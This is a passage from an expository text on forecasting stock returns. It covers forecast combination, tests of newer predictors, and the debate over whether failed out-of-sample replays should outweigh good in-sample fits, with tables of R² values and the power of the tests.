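The forecast return is D/P + (1 − D/E) × ROE, where D/P is the dividend-price ratio, D/E is the share of earnings that companies pay out as dividends, and ROE is their return on equity. With a dividend-price ratio of 4 percent, a payout of 50 percent and a return on equity of 6 percent, the forecast is 7 percent. The forecaster needs past averages of payouts and profitability, which are much steadier than stock returns. This version forecast better still, but it assumes that changes in valuation ratios reflect permanent changes in expected returns. If that is wrong, the formula replaces estimation error with bias.

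Welch and Goyal applied the two sign restrictions to monthly forecasts and accepted that they often help. Even with the restrictions, seven of the eleven predictors that were significant in-sample had a negative out-of-sample R². The best of the others, including the equity share of issuing, the Treasury bill rate and the dividend-price ratio, had an out-of-sample R² of 0.15 to 0.30 percent over the full test period, but a negative one over the last 30 years.

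They also found that the floor often replaces the regression, setting the forecast based on the dividend yield to zero in 54.2 percent of months. For another predictor, the relative valuation of high-risk and low-risk stocks, the restricted forecast beat the average only because the floor applied between 1957 and 1963. The floor was bound to help in the 1980s and 1990s, when many models predicted low returns and actual returns were high, and a researcher proposing it in 2005 would already know that.

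### Averaging many forecasts

In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) argue that, given the instability Welch and Goyal documented, forecasters should combine the predictors' forecasts instead of choosing among them. They fit a separate regression for each predictor, average the forecasts, and report significant gains over the historical average that are consistent over time.

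Averaging single-predictor forecasts reduces estimation error by shrinking every slope. Suppose ten unrelated predictors each have a true R² of 1 percent, and the forecaster has 50 observations. Compared with knowing the true slopes, leaving out all ten predictors raises expected squared error by about 10 percent of the noise variance. One regression on all ten raises it by about 20 percent, since estimating each slope adds 2 percent. Averaging ten single-predictor forecasts shrinks each slope to a tenth of its estimated size. This misses most of each predictor's effect, which adds 8.1 percent, but estimation noise adds only 0.2 percent. The total of 8.3 percent is below the 10 percent from using no predictors.

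The same shrinkage protects against breaks. If one of the ten predictors stops working, the average forecast contains only a tenth of its outdated slope, so the squared error from that slope is a hundredth of what it is in the predictor's own forecast.

Averaging also helps when the forecasts disagree. The MSFE of an equally weighted average of two forecasts is the mean of their MSFEs minus a quarter of the average squared gap between them. In the invented data, the line and the historical average had an average squared gap of 15.2, so a plain average of the two was far more accurate than either.

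Welch and Goyal tested a rule that, at each forecast date, considers every combination of predictors and uses the regression with the smallest past forecast errors. Its out-of-sample R² was −22.50 percent at one year and −14,465.67 percent at five years, the worst result in their study. The rule already chooses models by their out-of-sample errors, so out-of-sample testing does not protect a forecaster who uses it to search for the best model.

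Newer results put numbers on the gains from combining. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined forecasts from 13 of the Welch and Goyal predictors and tested them on US returns from 2007 to August 2019. Their data start only in 1996. Simple averages, medians and trimmed means had little or no value at one month but beat the historical average from three to 24 months. A version from Rapach and colleagues that gives more weight to predictors with small recent errors had these out-of-sample R² values:

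| Horizon (months) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted by recent accuracy | −0.27% | 5.00% | 13.00% | 32.91% | 56.57% |

The 24-month value is implausibly high as a guide to future performance, because the test covers only about six separate two-year periods, one of which contains the 2008 crash. The benchmark is probably also weak. An average that starts in 1996 includes two crashes by 2009, so it would have underestimated returns during the long rise that followed.

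Feng and colleagues also used the data to set the balance between equal weights and weights estimated to minimize the error. Their method put more than 90 percent of the emphasis on equal weights in 66 percent of months at a one-month horizon, compared with 29 percent at a 24-month horizon. When they extended the data to December 2024, the gains from combining weakened noticeably.

### Newer predictors, newer data

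Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 papers published after 2008, using data through the end of 2021. More than a third of the variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. The samples include the years in which the original researchers found each relationship, which favors the predictors.

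Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version with data to 2020, gives the slope for each half of the sample, which helps to distinguish breaks from other failures. The table shows a selection of old and new predictors. Slopes are comparable only within a row.

| Predictor | Data | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
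| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equity share of issuing | Annual | −8.10 | −0.15 | 7.96% | −0.32% |
| Kelly and Pruitt (2013) | Monthly | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3.79% | −2.21% |
| Atanasov, Møller and Priestley (2020) | Quarterly | −1.84 | −1.57 | 4.30% | −1.17% |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarterly | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.90% | 2.26% |
| Companies' accruals | Annual | 4.70 | 7.16 | 12.82% | 16.68% |

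The relationship between the equity share of new issues and later returns seems to have clearly broken, as the slope falls almost to zero in the second half of the sample. The predictor of Atanasov and colleagues has nearly the same slope in both halves but still forecasts worse than the historical average return, so unstable slopes don't explain every failure.

Accruals, the part of earnings that companies have not yet received in cash, are the strongest survivor. But their out-of-sample R² is higher than their in-sample R², and estimation error should make it lower, so luck probably contributed. We should expect some survivors by chance, since testing 29 useless, independent variables at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 77 percent of the time. The investment-capital ratio is more persuasive. It dates from 1991, was the best five-year forecaster in the earlier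 study, and still beats the average with 15 more years of data, although its slope has fallen by more than half.

The term spread has also done better at a long horizon than at a short one. Feng and colleagues estimated each predictor's regression on the first 54 months of their data (January 1996 to June 2000), then forecast the remaining months with an expanding window.

| Horizon (months) | Term spread, first 54 months | Term spread, out-of-sample | Dividend-price ratio, out-of-sample |
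| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.84% | −1.99% | 0.77% |
| 3 | 14.34% | −10.04% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 29.30% | −30.49% | 0.57% |
| 12 | 52.86% | −45.50% | 2.44% |
| 24 | 88.07% | 8.92% | −2.07% |

Among the 13 predictors, the term spread ranks tenth at 12 months and first at 24 months. Starting the forecasts a year earlier gives similar results, with −41.47 percent at 12 months and 7.02 percent at 24 months. This agrees with Welch and Goyal's five-year results, in which the spread was a good predictor from 1986 to 2005.

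The high in-sample values mean very little, because 54 months contain just over two separate two-year returns. With a 42-month sample, all 13 predictors, including last month's inflation, have a 24-month in-sample R² above 90 percent. Feng and colleagues measure fit against the historical average, so much of the fit probably comes from the regression's constant, which already reflects the high returns of the late 1990s.

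The term spread's out-of-sample gain at 24 months is better evidence, but it is still thin. Its Clark-West p-value at 24 months is 0.00, but so is that of the Treasury bill rate, whose out-of-sample R² is −72.17 percent. As the exchange-rate simulations showed, the test's usual critical values are unreliable for persistent predictors at long horizons. The test period also has only about ten separate two-year returns, and the spread was the best of 13 candidates. Its results at 12 months would have given a forecaster little reason to choose it for 24.

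## Whether a failed out-of-sample test should overrule a good fit

Most of the predictors that fitted stock returns over the full sample did worse than the historical average in out-of-sample forecasts. Some economists take these failures as a sign that the fit was spurious or that the relationship no longer holds. Others think the out-of-sample test was too weak to detect a real relationship.

### The case for relying on forecasts

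Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, tested whether advertising raises consumer spending. They used Clive Granger's definition of causation, under which one series causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other. They argued that such a test "must rely primarily on the out-of-sample forecasting performance" of the models. Using out-of-sample forecasts, they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on consumption, though they found some evidence that consumption affects advertising.

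Their position rests partly on the definition, since a claim about forecasts seems to call for forecasts as evidence. They also worry about searching through many models. Granger wrote in 1990 that with limited data and a huge number of possible models, someone who fits enough of them will find one that fits very well and is useless. Testing that model on data held back from the search should reveal the problem.

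### Inoue and Kilian's objection

Inoue and Kilian ask whether in-sample or out-of-sample tests give better evidence that a relationship exists in the population. They call a test unreliable if it passes useless predictors more often than its significance level allows. By that definition, overfitting alone does not make in-sample tests unreliable. Adding useless variables raises R², but the critical value of the F-test accounts for them, so a 5 percent test still passes useless variables only 5 percent of the time.

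Searching makes both the in-sample and the out-of-sample test unreliable. A researcher can run the out-of-sample test on many predictors and report only those that did well. The same selection can happen unintentionally if many researchers each try one predictor and journals publish only the significant results. The remedy is to compare the best result with the best that the same number of useless predictors would produce. Inoue and Kilian derived critical values that do this for both tests, and with them both tests pass useless predictors at the intended rate in large samples.

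If the two tests are equally reliable, the better test is the one that detects real relationships more often. An out-of-sample test loses information by splitting the sample, so Inoue and Kilian expected it to have less power, and they measured how much less by simulation. They used a predictor with a persistence of 0.9, varied the strength of the relationship, and started forecasting after 30 to 70 percent of the data. For each case they took 20,000 draws from the large-sample distributions of the test statistics and ran every test at the 10 percent level.

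The in-sample tests had more power than the out-of-sample tests for every slope and every split. For a slope in the middle of their range and a first forecast halfway through the sample, the formulas give these detection rates:

| Test, 10 percent level | Share of samples in which it detects the predictor |
| --- | --- |
| In-sample, one-sided | 70% |
| In-sample, two-sided | 57% |
| Replay with an expanding window, MSE-F | 45% |

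The one-sided test does best because it uses the sign that theory predicts for the slope. For example, a high dividend yield should be followed by high returns, so the researcher can ignore negative slopes. Inoue and Kilian knew of no out-of-sample test that could use this information.

They found one exception. When the researcher searched over two predictors, only one of which was real, and used critical values that accounted for the search, an out-of-sample test with an expanding window had more power than the two-sided in-sample test for some slopes and sample splits. The one-sided in-sample test still had more power than every out-of-sample test.

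Inoue and Kilian think structural breaks weaken the case for out-of-sample tests. If a predictor never had any effect, there is no relationship to break, so a break cannot explain why an in-sample test would find predictability. If the predictor worked for part of the sample, the in-sample test is right to detect it, and an out-of-sample test may miss it. The in-sample test fails only in contrived cases, such as a slope that changes sign exactly halfway through the sample and keeps the same size.

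This argument is valid for the hypothesis that Inoue and Kilian test, which is that the predictor never worked. But a forecaster wants to know whether it works now, and a significant full-sample fit doesn't establish that it does.

### What the split costs

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015), showed exactly what a replay leaves out. The Wald statistic is the standard full-sample test of whether coefficients are zero, and for a single predictor it is the square of the t-statistic. Take the total reduction in squared forecast errors from using the predictor, divided by the error variance. This is nearly the MSE-F statistic. For one-period forecasts with errors of constant variance and one added predictor, in large samples,

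out-of-sample statistic ≈ W(all data) − W(data before the first forecast) + ln(λ)

where W is the Wald statistic and λ is the share of the data before the first forecast. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, even with as few as 34 forecasts.

By this formula, a replay subtracts the evidence from the early years. Suppose the first forecast comes halfway through the sample and the full-sample t-statistic is 2.5, so W is 6.25. To pass a 5 percent test, W must have grown by about 2.25 since the halfway point. If the t-statistic at that point was 1.8, W has grown by 3.0 and the predictor passes. If it was 2.3, W has grown by only 1.0 and the predictor fails, even though the full-sample evidence is the same and the early evidence was stronger.

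An out-of-sample test loses the most power when its forecasts start late in the sample. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting three quarters of the way through, rather than one quarter, loses as much power as throwing away 42 percent of the data. They don't recommend starting as early as possible, because the first coefficient estimates would be erratic. They conclude that out-of-sample tests are poorly suited to testing whether a coefficient is zero. The critical values of the common test statistic also change with the error variance, while the full-sample test is easy to correct for this.

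Their formula also implies that if the slope is constant, the full-sample estimate already contains all the information about it, and how the evidence is divided between early and late years is luck. The next table gives the chance that a predictor with a given full-sample t-statistic passes a 5 percent replay that starts halfway. This chance is the same whether or not the true slope is zero.

| Full-sample t-statistic | Chance of passing the replay |
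| --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 45% |
| 2.5 | 63% |
| 3.0 | 75% |
| 4.0 | 89% |

For a reader who knows the full-sample t-statistic, an out-of-sample replay adds information about whether the predictor is real only if the relationship may have changed or the model is wrong in some other way.

### Welch and Goyal's answer

Welch and Goyal's reply centers on their doubt that the model is stable and correctly specified. They accept that the in-sample test has more power if the model has those properties. They compare an out-of-sample test to routine checks for autocorrelated errors or unequal variances. Such checks can only lose power if the model is right, but researchers run them because it may be wrong.

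Welch and Goyal also object to how their critics measured power. They argue that nobody should propose a predictor that isn't significant in-sample, however well it forecasts, so the out-of-sample test matters only for predictors that have already passed the in-sample test. Power should then be the share of those predictors that also pass the out-of-sample test. Welch and Goyal simulated histories in which each predictor's estimated slope is the true one and never changes. The table gives the share of simulations in which the out-of-sample test was significant at the 5 percent level.

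| Predictor | Horizon | All simulations | Simulations significant in-sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book-to-market | 1 year | 42% | 67% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 1 year | 47% | 77% |
| Net equity expansion | 1 year | 57% | 78% |
| Equity share of issuing | 1 year | 72% | 85% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 5 years | 21% | 69% |
| Net equity expansion | 5 years | 21% | 70% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 5 years | 22% | 78% |

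The figures in the last column are probably too high, because the simulations use the estimated slopes, which tend to be exaggerated for predictors that became known for a significant fit. Welch and Goyal also report that in the simulations where book-to-market was significant in-sample, it forecast better than the average 78 percent of the time, and that no simulation did as badly as the real forecasts. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the real forecasts fell short by only 0.01 percentage points and 22 percent of those simulations must have ended at or below zero.

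A good diagnostic also has to fail the predictors that should fail, and the table doesn't measure that. By Hansen and Timmermann's formula, a useless predictor that passes the in-sample test by luck still has about a 56 percent chance of passing a halfway replay. A real and stable predictor with an 80 percent chance of passing the in-sample test has, once it passes, a 74 percent chance of passing the replay. The replay therefore separates real predictors from lucky ones only weakly. It is much better at finding relationships that have ended, as Clark and McCracken's simulations in the previous section showed.

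Welch and Goyal are right that a replay is a reasonable check on stability, but Inoue and Kilian are right that a failed replay is weak evidence that a predictor never worked.

Welch and Goyal's other argument is about when the forecasts failed. If a replay fails only because it has too little data, the forecasts should be worst early on, when the slope estimates are poorest, and should improve as data accumulate. The stock-return models instead forecast well until the mid-1970s and badly afterwards. A test that gave later forecasts more weight would have more power and would make these models look even worse.

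This is a better argument than the one about conditional power, because a lack of data cannot explain the pattern. Bad luck could explain some of the later losses, but the largest would be rare for a stable predictor, as the previous section showed.

### Whether a replay is harder to fool

In 2015, Francis Diebold, whose name is on the best-known test of equal accuracy, sided with the critics of pseudo-out-of-sample tests, arguing that splitting the sample wastes data. He recommends full-sample comparisons as simpler and more compelling, and he argues that pseudo-out-of-sample tests are not necessarily a good way to guard against overfitting, let alone the best or only way. Full-sample comparisons can also fail. In Hansen's experiment with interest rates, AIC chose ten lags when a model with two forecast best.

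Diebold conceded that in samples of ordinary size, searching over many models may be less likely to produce a false positive in a replay than in a full-sample test. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, their published reply, measured the difference by simulating 50 observations of an outcome that nothing predicts. A researcher tries every model that uses a fixed number of variables from a pool. In-sample, the chance that at least one model beats the benchmark by the margin usually required for significance at the 5 percent level rises to more than 70 percent with a pool of 25 variables. The out-of-sample version estimates the coefficients on one sample and scores them on another. For models with four variables, the chance then reaches 5 percent, the in-sample chance for a single model, only with a pool of 20 variables, which means trying 4,845 models.

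The protection is weaker for small models. By the same formulas, testing only about eight useless predictors, one at a time, gives a researcher a 5 percent chance of beating the benchmark out of sample by that margin.

This seems to contradict Inoue and Kilian, who found that an out-of-sample test offers no extra protection, but the two results use different critical values. Inoue and Kilian give each test the critical value that suits it, while Hansen and Timmermann hold both tests to the same margin. Estimation error puts out-of-sample forecasts at a disadvantage, which makes that margin hard to meet for any model, whether or not it has real predictive power. Hansen and Timmermann note that the case for out-of-sample tests weakens considerably if the researcher corrects for this disadvantage, as the Clark-West test does.

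They advise reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. Good forecasts are more likely to be luck when the model fits poorly in-sample. Welch and Goyal follow the same principle when they ignore the forecasts of predictors that fail in-sample.

### The same arguments at ten years

All of these results weaken when the outcome is a ten-year return. Inoue and Kilian's proof about reliability assumes that errors can't be predicted from earlier errors. Overlapping ten-year outcomes violate that assumption because their errors share years. Correct critical values then have to come from simulations, which depend on assumptions about the predictor. Engel and Wu's simulations for the dollar, described earlier, show that the usual critical values can fail badly for both kinds of test.

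The argument about power still holds, but the gap in power between in-sample and out-of-sample tests matters less because every test is weak. The next table applies the large-sample formulas to eighty years of data and a predictor with a one-year R² of 5 percent and a persistence of 0.9. All tests are at the 5 percent level, and the out-of-sample forecasts start halfway through the data.

| Test | One-year returns | Ten-year returns |
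| --- | --- | --- |
| In-sample, one-sided | 65% | 48% |
| In-sample, two-sided | 53% | 36% |
| Replay | 41% | 28% |

The ten-year figures are optimistic, especially for the replay. Its first regression uses 31 overlapping pairs from forty years of data, which contain only four separate ten-year returns. If a predictor fails a ten-year replay, it is therefore still quite possible that the predictor is real. Moving from ten-year to one-year outcomes raises the power of the two-sided in-sample test by 17 percentage points, while replacing the ten-year replay with the ten-year in-sample test raises power by 8. A researcher who wants to know whether the relationship exists should therefore test it at one year.

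Welch and Goyal's conditional measure becomes misleading at long horizons. At five years, only about a fifth of their simulated histories produced a significant replay, although the predictor was real in all of them. Among the histories that passed the in-sample test, the rate was still about 70 to 80 percent. Those histories are rare, and they tend to be the ones in which chance made the relationship look strong, which also makes a significant replay more likely. The conditional rate can therefore be high even when the replay adds very little independent information.

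Long horizons weaken the timing argument most. Thirty years contain only three separate ten-year returns. A predictor with the properties above has a ten-year R² of 21 percent, yet even a forecaster who knew its slope exactly would predict three such returns less accurately than the true average about 34 percent of the time. One market crash or boom can determine whether the late forecasts look like a failure. Late failures at the one-year horizon are much better evidence of a break, because a researcher can see in which years they happened and whether they continued.

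Searching is also harder to rule out as the explanation for a good result. A ten-year replay has few separate outcomes, so one or two large events can produce a lucky result. The replay also uses the same history that led researchers to the predictor, which is why Welch and Goyal say their own out-of-sample results are not truly out of sample. New data would be a cleaner test, but they arrive slowly. For a predictor first proposed in 2001, only two separate ten-year returns had been completed by the end of 2026.

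Some recent work tests when a predictor works rather than whether it works. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) compares forecasting methods separately in different states of the world, such as recessions and expansions. In its simulations, a joint test over all states loses power when one method is much better in a state that occurs 30 percent of the time and the methods are nearly equal otherwise. Separate tests for each state lose much less. Such tests could help explain why predictors succeed mainly in episodes like the 1973–75 oil shock. They are of little use at a ten-year horizon, because a state that occurs 30 percent of the time would include only about two of the seven separate outcomes.

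*Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) addresses a different weakness, the vanishing variance that makes nested models hard to compare. It proposes a test for direct forecasts that avoids this problem without discarding data. A better test can use the available outcomes more efficiently, but it doesn't increase their number.

### Different questions and a real disagreement

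Much of the dispute disappears once each side states its hypothesis. For example, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler proposed the equity share of issuing in 2000 as evidence about how companies raise money, in particular that they sell shares when later returns will be low. That claim depends on the in-sample relationship. Other economists asked whether an investor could have used the variable to time the market and found it unreliable, and Welch and Goyal agree with both sides.

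They also agree with Campbell and Thompson that nobody should use out-of-sample performance as the primary evidence. The remaining dispute is over how confident economists should be, before any test, that a relationship is stable. If they have strong theoretical reasons to expect a constant slope, a failed out-of-sample test should barely change their minds, because stable models often fail such tests. If they think most relationships between financial variables eventually change, the same failure is strong evidence that this one has. The evidence in the previous section favors the second view for stock returns, though it comes from one country's history and largely from the same few decades.

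The table sets out the evidence that suits each purpose, and how much a failed replay should count.

| Purpose | Most suitable evidence | Weight of a failed replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out whether the predictor and the outcome were related over the sample | A full-sample test on one-year outcomes, with simulated critical values that allow for any search, and one-sided if theory gives the sign | Small |
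| Finding out whether the relationship still holds | Slopes in different periods and a running total of forecast errors | Large if the failures come late and cover many separate outcomes |
| Finding out whether a past forecaster would have gained from the predictor | A replay that uses only information available at the time, scored by out-of-sample R² | Decisive, however good the fit |
| Deciding whether to use the predictor for the next forecast | Clark and McCracken's break-even test, together with evidence that the relationship still holds | Moderate, because the early forecasts had less data than exists now |
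| Choosing among many models | Full-sample comparisons that allow for the whole search, and a replay as a check | Large for models with many coefficients |
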